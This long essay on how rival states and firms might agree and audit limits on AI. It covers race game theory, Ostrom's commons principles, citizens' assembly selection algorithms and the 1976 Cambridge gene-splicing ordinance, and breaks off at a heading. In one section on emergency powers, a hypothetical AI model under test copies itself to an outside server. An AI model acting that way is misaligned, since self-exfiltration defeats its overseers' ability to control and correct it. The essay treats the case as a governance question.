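# Democratic mechanisms for agreeing and auditing mutual limits on powerful technologies

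## When would rivals keep a shared limit on a technology?

A mutual limit is a restriction that each party accepts on condition that the others also accept and keep it. Governments have negotiated such limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed within hours. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, replied that the race does not stop even if the chief executives agree. Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

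If two towns share a lake and each agrees to keep motor trawlers off it so long as the other does, they have a mutual limit. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement; here, each town sends an observer to walk the other's harbour. An audit is an outsider's examination of an organisation's systems, records and conduct against a stated standard. For example, an engineer from a third town might go through a boatyard's order book and measure its engines. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Sixty townspeople could spend four weekends with biologists and boat owners and then advise on how large an engine the lake can bear.

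Pluralism is the lasting coexistence of people and societies with different values, under institutions that let them keep those differences. One town may hold the lake sacred while the other lives by selling fish, and both can sign the agreement. Separation of powers divides rule-making, enforcement and adjudication among bodies that can check one another. The council that writes the engine rule does not command the wardens, and a court hears the appeal of a boat owner whom the wardens have fined.

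Someone has to choose a mutual limit, check whether the parties keep it, and respond to any breach. The choice depends largely on how much risk people will accept and for what benefit, and engineers have no special standing to settle that. Checking is a factual matter that takes skill and access, while responding to a breach takes power over the party at fault. So far, AI developers have done part of the choosing, each for itself. In *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, wrote that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds above which a model warrants extra caution. The companies have no common benchmark, and by his account they move their thresholds for fear of losing their edge.

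### Why restraint by one side is unstable

A party that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages of caution and may gain little safety, since its rival can still create the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would put human survival at risk. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States abstains, and it considers the result, whether loss of control or Chinese military dominance, equally bad. A government that puts its own survival first will build, accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe to avoid a 20% chance.

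Amodei put a similar limit on his own proposal. As the citizens' movement Eumans noted in a September 2026 opinion piece for Eunews, he wrote that developers in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Each month of such a slowdown reduces the lead that made it possible. Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between countries, and say that the companies and officials who oppose binding domestic rules point to the international race.

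### Two games and a deterrence condition

Whether a mutual limit can do better depends on what a party gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this. In the stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to stay if he expects the others to stay, but does better to take the hare if he suspects that someone will leave.

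Here, "pacing" means keeping the limit and "racing" means breaking it. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| | The other side paces | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side paces | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 in the stag hunt; 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the stag hunt, where racing alone brings 3, a side's best choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to the other side pacing. Pacing brings 4*q* on average, and racing brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pacing is better when 4*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* is above 2/3. At 60% confidence, a side that would much prefer joint restraint still races, because racing brings 2.6 on average and pacing brings 2.4. Joint pacing and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so the same two rivals can settle into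 either.

If the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, racing brings 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which exceeds 4*q* for every *q* from 0 to 1. Complete trust no longer helps, since a side that is sure of the other's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Both sides race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

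Inspections and penalties can change that result. Suppose that inspectors detect secret racing with probability *d*, and that a detected racer loses *s*, in the same units as the payoffs. Against a side that paces, racing then brings 5 − *d* × *s* on average, while pacing brings 4. Pacing is the better choice when *d* × *s* exceeds 1, so with a penalty of 4, inspectors must catch more than one violation in four. In general, *d* × *s* must exceed the gain from cheating, so a heavier penalty can make up for some weakness in inspection. If racing alone brought 9 instead of 5, a penalty of 4 would fail even with perfect detection. This calculation assumes that the other parties always impose the penalty. If they did so only half the time, inspectors would have to catch twice as many violations.

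Trust still matters after the parties add a penalty. If every detected racer is penalized, even when both sides race, pacing is the better choice when *q* is above 2 − *d* × *s*, where *d* × *s* is the expected penalty. With an expected penalty of 1.5, each side must therefore think the other is more than 50% likely to pace. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Pacing is the better choice regardless of what the other side does only if the expected penalty is above 2.

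### Which game describes AI?

Landemore and Tang argue that both AI races are stag hunts. In their view, any company or government confident that its rivals will slow down would gain more by slowing down with them than by taking a brief lead, which could end in disaster for the leader too. The parties would therefore need assurance rather than coercion, and no single world power would have to take charge.

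Katzke and Futerman reach the same game, which they call a trust dilemma, by starting from an assumption made by people who favour a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is completed. A system that escaped control could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, and if it did not escape, the few people in command of it could overturn their own country's government. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build it. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a side that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, if one reads the row player's payoff first, swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description of the game.) With these numbers, cooperating is the better choice once the other side's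 probability of cooperating exceeds 1/9, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. However, the threshold is low because of the wide gap between 10 and 1, and they chose those numbers to illustrate the game.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a single-round game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. He finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative existential risks.

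Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the point at which one game becomes the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in their definition, AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In their model the country that develops it first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either imposes a cost *c* on both, which stands for catastrophic risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

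(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt, when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival: the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by what being first is worth. To take invented numbers, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, and a shared cost above 16 is enough to make joint caution stable.

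*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt. The post sets the value of a joint pause at zero and assumes that an AI that escapes its builder's control is equally disastrous for both sides. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe must exceed *W* / (*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and at ninety-nine times it is 1%. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, which answers people who argue for racing because a rival's victory would be terrible.

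Crossing that line is not enough to make a pause worthwhile, though, because a side that fears losing must also trust the other to hold back. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a pause is worthwhile only for a side that is certain the other will hold back. At a 20% risk, it needs to be about 44% confident, and at 50%, about 11%. One commenter on the post also questioned the ratio itself, arguing that an ageing leader may see fast development as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, and would then put a very high value on winning.

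These analyses differ less than their labels suggest. In all of them, the answer depends on how the shared danger compares with the prize for being first, and none of them measures either. Leaders also act on their own estimates. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that puts the risk of the technology at 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 20% faces a stag hunt. Such differences are likely. Eunews, for example, cites a Reuters report that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. Abraham and colleagues say their model leaves out differing perceptions, among other things. Since neither side can be sure how the other sees the payoffs, relying on assurance alone looks risky. Detection is useful in both games, and a penalty guards against the possibility that the rival is playing a prisoner's dilemma.

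A penalty for breaking a shared limit has to arrive before the technology is built. In ordinary repeated games, players who value the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would happen only once and would end the game. In their model, the weight of the interim rounds is *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a round passes without AGI. The weight is 9 if that chance is 90%, but only 1 if it is 50%. Rivals who believe AGI is near therefore have little to fear from later retaliation.

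Whether rivals would keep a limit also depends heavily on what it covers. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. They are hopeful about a narrower limit on superintelligence projects, which need very large data centres that outsiders can observe. They concede that projects could stop needing such data centres if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing.

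### Coercion by agreement

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) is a well-known source outside AI for the idea of penalties that the parties impose on themselves. Hardin, an ecologist, described a pasture open to all. Each herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, noting that society forbids and punishes bank robbery rather than asking robbers to be responsible. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. In terms of the games above, he treated the commons as a prisoner's dilemma and looked for a penalty large enough to end it.

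In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Elinor Ostrom disputed Hardin's view that users cannot escape the trap by themselves. Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, had compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems around the world, some of which had lasted for generations. She first looked for the particular rules that made them last, but found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do. These were too many, so she looked instead for broader regularities, which she called design principles.

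In the lasting cases, the resource and the group had clear boundaries. Rules fitted local conditions, and those who benefited more contributed more. Most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties began low and rose with repeated offences, and users had a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Higher levels of government recognised the users' right to make rules, and larger systems were organised in nested layers. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles, and about two-thirds supported them.

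Experiments help explain why participation matters. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight players a shared resource to harvest. Players who could not talk overused it even more than theory predicts. When they could pay to fine one another, gross returns rose, but players fined so freely that the cost of the fines substantially reduced their net returns. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return. In rural Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had villagers play a similar game about time spent in a forest. In five villages the players could talk. In five others the experimenters announced an official limit, weakly enforced by a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for excess. Villagers under the official limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked.

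Ostrom did not think that people always cooperate. "There are settings in which they will grab like mad," she said in an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people's livelihoods* (2014). At the end of her Nobel lecture, she stressed that well-kept resources have users who hold a long-term stake in them and put effort into monitoring and building trust.

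Several of her conditions are hard to reproduce between states. A light penalty for a first offence makes sense when someone takes an extra hour of irrigation water, but less so when one breach might decide the contest. Villages with secure rights have a government that recognises them, but no government stands above the United States and China. Monitoring is also riskier, because an inspector in a weapons laboratory may learn things that the host's army needs to hide, while a farmer watching a neighbour's ditch learns nothing dangerous. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security.

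The most awkward difference is in who counts as a user. An irrigator who helps write the rule also runs short of water if it fails. With AI, a few companies and two governments control most of the activity, and nearly everyone else shares the risk without a say in the rules. Ostrom's finding about monitors still applies, since the other parties have little reason to trust an inspector who answers to only one of them. Landemore and Tang make that complaint about evaluators whom AI companies engage and who judge by the companies' own thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

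## What can a citizens' assembly decide about a dangerous technology?

Landemore and Tang want an assembly that answers to neither companies nor governments, but every assembly gets its question, money and audience from someone, usually a public authority that commissions it. Suppose a parliament asks how much risk of a serious accident the country should accept from new AI models, and what it should get in return. That wording assumes new models will come and leaves out whether they should. A careful organiser therefore appoints an advisory group from opposing sides of the dispute to settle the question and choose the witnesses.

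### From invitation to reply

Organisers then write to thousands of randomly chosen residents. Typically 2% to 5% accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), so 10,000 letters bring in 200 to 500 volunteers. In some countries the organisers first have to choose which towns to write to. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) covers that earlier draw, using data from a German assembly on nutrition. A second lottery picks the panel from the volunteers, adjusted so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education. This adjusted lottery is the usual form of sortition, or selection by lot.

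The members meet over several weekends. They hear from experts who disagree, and question them. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Baobao Zhang described a planned American assembly on AI in which witnesses would write short memos, present them and then answer the members' questions. Facilitators usually split the members into small groups so that quiet people speak too, and each group drafts proposals. The whole assembly merges and amends the drafts, votes on each one, and publishes a report that gives the size of each majority.

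After the assembly reports, officials decide whether to act on its recommendations. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that public authorities must give an assembly official standing, funding and a commitment to act on the results. The commitment is most useful if officials make it before they know the recommendations. They can promise, for example, to answer every recommendation within six months and to give reasons for each one they reject. Parliament can then still reject proposals, but it cannot quietly drop the ones it dislikes.

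### Who gets a seat

Graduates accept invitations more often than other people, so a plain lottery among volunteers would select too many of them. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Quotas correct the panel's make-up but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. The older selection methods made those chances far more unequal than necessary. They added people one at a time, based only on who seemed unlikely to cause a breach of the quotas later.

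In an invented example, organisers choose a panel of two from 20 volunteers. The panel must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate, so it must pair a female graduate with a male non-graduate or a male graduate with a female non-graduate. A rule of the older type might start with the scarcest trait, drawing one of the five non-graduates at random and then a partner who completes the quotas. The pool's only male non-graduate has a one in five chance of being drawn. The ten female graduates can be chosen only if he is, so each has a 2% chance.

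| Volunteers | Number in the pool | Each one's chance, scarcest trait first | Each one's chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 10 | 2% | 6.7% |
| Men with a degree | 5 | 16% | 6.7% |
| Women without a degree | 4 | 20% | 8.3% |
| Men without a degree | 1 | 20% | 66.7% |

Flanigan and colleagues put into use an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. In the example, if *p* is the probability of drawing a pair with a female graduate, each female graduate has a chance of *p*/10 and each male graduate has a chance of (1 − *p*)/5. Raising *p* increases the first chance and reduces the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 2/3, where each graduate has a 1 in 15 chance. An equal chance for all 20 volunteers would be 1 in 10, but the quotas rule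 that out.

A real pool allows too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and computes the fairest lottery over them. It then keeps adding panels that make the lottery fairer until no such panel remains. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with an older algorithm, LEGACY, on data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. For a panel of 110 from a pool of 1,727, the average chance was 6.4%, and the lowest rose from at most 0.03% under LEGACY to 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The organisers of an assembly in Michigan turned the result into a public draw by numbering 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and using lottery machines to pick the three digits. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%.

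The bottom row of the table shows a weakness of LEXIMIN, which raises low chances without regard to high ones. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) gives this as the reason why volunteers can gain so much by misreporting their traits. In the example, a male graduate who hides his degree raises his chance from 6.7% to about 36%. An algorithm that holds down the highest chance instead often leaves many people with no chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) aim to make the draw among permitted panels as random as possible. In the simplest version, every permitted panel is equally likely. The example has 30 permitted pairs, and each female graduate belongs to only one of them, so her chance would be 3.3%, half of what LEXIMIN gives her. They also offer a version that fixes each person's chance first.

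A selection algorithm can only choose among people who answered the invitation letter. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the *Nature* article in which LEXIMIN appeared, notes that volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" make up for it. Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers record. If people who trust institutions are more willing to volunteer, a panel with a representative mix of ages and education levels will still trust institutions more than the public does. Organisers can ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and add a quota for that, but they have to guess which attitudes matter.

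### Which tasks suit an assembly

Even a perfectly selected citizens' assembly would be the wrong body for some tasks. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance.

An assembly is best suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. Scientists cannot measure how the harm of a catastrophe compares with the value of winning the AI race, but an assembly could at least give a range. Its members could state the highest risk they would accept, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, and specialists would then estimate whether a particular project exceeds it.

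The specialists will disagree, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything, so most put the chance lower. An assembly that sets a 1% ceiling must therefore also say whose estimate counts. It might tell officials to act on the median estimate, or on the highest one that a reputable group defends. That choice is also a judgement about risk, and members can make it without training in computer science.

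A citizens' assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. If a developer finds that a model under test has copied itself to an outside server, investigators have hours to read the logs and trace the copy, while an assembly takes months to recruit and meet. Sharing the details might also help someone repeat the attack. Xiyue sees little reason to put citizens in charge of such an investigation, but does not call them incapable of following the incident.

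It is harder to say who should choose the response to an emergency. Officials must act fast, but a frightened government can do a great deal of harm in a week. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set limits on emergency action in advance. In the case of the escaped model, an assembly might have recommended a year earlier that the regulator be allowed to order any developer to disconnect a model for 72 hours, or for longer with a judge's consent. The regulator could demand technical logs but not customers' conversations, and it would have to publish its reasons within a month. Nobody would then have to deliberate about these points during the emergency, and the developer and the public would know beforehand what the regulator could do. These limits would have legal force only if a legislature enacted them. They can also be wrong for an event that nobody foresaw. If 72 hours is too short to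 find every copy, the regulator must either break the rule or let the model run, so the assembly should also say who may grant an exception.

Xiyue also thinks assemblies are well suited to reviewing officials' conduct afterwards, because members compare what officials did with norms that the public had accepted. The scheme should add a fresh lottery to choose members for the review, which would involve little expense. Otherwise, the people who wrote the bounds would also judge whether officials kept to them, and they might defend their own drafting.

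### Who would certify "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement on Superintelligence makes public consent a condition of building a technology, and is a good test of this division of labour. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised the statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Chase Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The text does not name anyone to decide when either condition has been met.

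The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described a possible procedure for the scientific condition in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate. As with the approval of medicines, a company would have to show independent experts with no financial stake that the harms were acceptably small. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, answered that a ban needs a statutory definition, and that any definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves open problems in mathematics. He added that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would leave the work to one licensed group with a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark replied that the law could list the harms a developer must rule out instead of defining superintelligence.

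Tegmark's procedure would not quite certify the consensus the signatories ask for, because a panel of a dozen experts can approve a project while the field remains split. An assembly could set the level of proof and later review whether the experts really had no stake, but it could not settle whether a system is controllable, which is a technical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which shows what the prohibition could look like, would have an Executive Council govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Governments would then have the main say over when the halt ends.

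Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge a particular proposal. In a poll of Americans that the institute published with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but people who did not support the status quo did not necessarily reject a race.

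Support can also grow for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how economic dependence on AI could produce wide public support for further development, because the drawbacks of restraint are easier to see than the risks. Companies have a motive to encourage this support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who recalled hearing colleagues talk of a need to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would not stop the company from building it.

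An assembly is harder to win over with a one-sided pitch, because its members hear the other side. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for the use of personal data, in which a panel chosen by lot deliberates and gives or refuses consent on behalf of a whole group. Such a panel could also test public support for superintelligence, with approval requiring a set share of the vote. Suppose exactly half the population would say yes after hearing the evidence. If a panel of 100 were a true random sample and its members voted independently, 60 or more would say yes about 3% of the time, and 67 or more less than once in a thousand. A two-thirds rule would therefore make approval through chance in selecting the panel very unlikely, but it would not protect against a slanted briefing that pushed every member the same way. Several panels with separately chosen witnesses would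 therefore be safer than one large panel.

The panels would also have to meet after the scientific finding, so that members knew what they were consenting to, and people would need a way to withdraw consent if the evidence changed. These rules would still leave open whose consent is necessary. *The perpetual technological cage* warns that if the United States and China build superintelligence without major international reform, they will forbid it to everyone else, by force if necessary. Consent from Americans and Chinese would then decide the matter for several billion people who had not been asked. One of thezvi's readers suspected that the condition can never be met, and asked whether any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever satisfied both tests. That would be a strong reason to drop the condition for most technologies, but some signatories would no doubt accept the delay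 for one that might kill everyone.

### Expertise and framing

The obvious objection is that assembly members know little about AI when they arrive. Zhang's assembly would not test them before they vote, but surveys before and after the assembly would show whether they had learned anything. Most legislators are not specialists either, and rely on advisers. Yet a member who has learned what a neural network is may still be unable to tell which of two professors is right when they disagree about the next one. The objection is weakest when the assembly decides how much risk to accept and leaves others to estimate the risk.

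Control over the briefing is a more serious problem, because it can distort even a judgement about values. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans serving two-year terms. From texts submitted to it, the council would pick three constitutions, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Before choosing, the members would take a three-month course with materials from AI experts in government and industry. Developers would therefore help to teach the people who regulate them, and would supply some of the texts those people choose from.

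*Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* reports on a citizens' jury, a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, that discussed AI in future energy systems. Its organisers used speculative fiction and AI-generated images to help the jurors imagine the technology, and studied how such methods affected what the jurors could discuss and decide. Participants at the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* workshop raised a similar worry about AI moderators, cautioning that a moderator which decides what to ask and what to keep has real power over the result.

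Organisers can reduce this power, though not eliminate it, by letting each side choose its own witnesses, publishing all the briefings, and allowing members to call more experts and rewrite the question. Being able to rewrite the question matters most for a limit on technology, because members who may only choose between two speeds of development cannot recommend a halt.

### Why should everyone else accept the result?

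Even if the panel is fair and the briefing balanced, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving it the decision, because residents who disagree would be asked to defer blindly. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that members begin as a representative sample of the population, but weeks of evidence are meant to change their minds. By the end they may hold views that most people outside do not share. A resident who disagrees did not choose the members and cannot instruct or remove them. She also cannot assume that she would have joined the majority if she had attended, since some members heard the same evidence and voted the other way.

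Defenders answer that people defer to courts, juries and central banks all the time. Lafont contrasts assemblies with elected representatives, over whom voters keep some control, however weak. She would still use assemblies to start public debate, especially where the members' conclusion differs from majority opinion, so that others can examine their reasons and decide whether they are persuaded. Her argument is a strong objection to using an assembly alone to certify buy-in, because a consent assembly estimates what the public would think if it knew more, while buy-in ordinarily means what people actually think. A referendum after the assembly would partly answer this objection, because voters could read the members' reasons and still vote no.

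Some political scientists object to asking strangers with no stake in the result to reason together. In their view, people take part in politics as members of churches, unions, parties and movements. They work out what they want inside those groups, and they accept a defeat because the group will be there to try again. One example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota whose members include suburban churches, Islamic centres and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim members welcomed the ruling. The leaders had been meeting monthly to bargain over their differences, and the coalition stayed together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state Senate with a one-vote majority.

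A citizens' assembly has nothing like this behind it, because its members disperse when it ends. If a government later drops the limit they recommended, no organisation exists to mobilise voters against it. This seems a more serious defect than any lack of expertise, because a mutual limit is useful only while it lasts. The same critics do allow citizens' juries a supporting role, but they think longer-lasting assemblies would do better because members would form durable ties. Lasting groups can be slow, though. Patients, donor families and doctors in the United States took ten years to agree on a formula for allocating donated kidneys, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long. Such groups also leave out people who belong to no organisation, whom a lottery can reach.

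### Assembly or legislature?

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the benefit of society. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, begins her case for sortition by observing that society appears in their text only as a beneficiary. The purpose of AI is not a technical question, and she thinks the people who will live with the answer should help decide it. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she also claimed that a group drawn from the whole population can reach better decisions because its members see a problem from more angles than professional politicians do. Procaccia adds in *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that assembly members are like legislators who have sworn never to seek another term, so they owe nothing to a party or a donor.

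That independence is also the best argument for leaving the decision to a legislature, because voters cannot punish assembly members for what they decide. Legislators can lose their seats, and they have to weigh a limit on AI alongside taxes, defence and jobs, while an assembly with one question can ignore how its answer affects other policies. Frazier doubts that the US Congress can do this job. He notes that it has been slow to legislate on AI and that a large share of Americans would reject whatever it decided, though that distrust does not make an assembly's decision binding.

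A citizens' assembly can tell legislators how much risk an informed public would accept, and can embarrass them if they ignore the answer. Only the legislature can turn that answer into a limit that other countries have reason to match. A foreign government deciding whether to adopt a similar limit will look for a law or a treaty, because it cannot rely on a recommendation.

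## What happened when citizens judged risky technologies?

A recommendation can become law quickly when the officials who asked for it have the power to enact it. On 21 December 1976 a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Seven weeks later the city council made almost all of the panel's advice binding.

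### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Harvard University planned a laboratory for the work, and its scientists disagreed about whether altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. That day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, released guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had to control access and keep its air pressure low, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4, the strictest level, also required airlocks, showers, and treatment of waste and air.

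On 7 July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and later extended the halt by three more. Experiments at the lower levels continued. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by activists who wanted a national moratorium, objected that nobody had measured the risks behind the NIH's ranking. The activists also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers for both sides at the council's hearings.

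The city manager, James Sullivan, then set up a review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he said he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because it would turn into a contest for the neutral votes, and a board of knowledgeable scientists because nearly all of them would already have made up their minds. He instead approached residents from different walks of life, among them a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, and one member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None of the members did research for a living, but Sullivan picked them himself, so the board was not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense.

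The board had to judge whether P3 experiments could harm public health in the city. Its members heard at least 35 people over 75 hours and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They agreed unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told the *Crimson* that the board had impressed them.

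The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) allowed P3 experiments only with organisms that also met a biological standard called EK2, which required a weakened strain unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. It banned experiments that the NIH ranked as more hazardous. Laboratories had to test the organisms for resistance to antibiotics, check workers' intestines for them, and report unusual illnesses to the city. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed each proposal and visited the sites. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. If the NIH later relaxed the containment level for an experiment, the change applied in Cambridge only if the committee approved it.

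Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and then voted with the other eight councillors to pass the ordinance. Barbara Ackerman, who had steered it through, said the city could not stop the research anyway. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that she expected scientists barred from their laboratories to work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. A country that limits a technology alone faces the same problem, because the work can move elsewhere. But the board's extra rules were mild, so a laboratory had little to gain by moving.

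The city continued its oversight in 1978, when members of the Biohazards Committee inspected Harvard's new laboratory and asked about accidents and waste (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). Their chairman found the precautions extensive but wanted to account for improbable events such as vandalism. When companies became interested in the technique, the council brought back the review board to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). It later extended the rules to private firms by 8 votes to 1 and made the firms share the cost of enforcement staff (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

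Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, helped anchor the biotechnology industry there. According to the historian Robin Scheffler, whose research is described in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, settled rules gave lenders and property developers the sign they wanted that long-term investment in laboratories was safe. Firms also had Harvard and MIT next door, so the case shows only that strict rules need not drive an industry away.

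The geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, said that almost all of the debate concerned accidental release and that people ignored deliberate misuse. The review board's instructions dealt with containment, monitoring and accidents such as fire. A panel can work carefully through such a list and still miss a danger that isn't on it.

### Two reactors in South Korea

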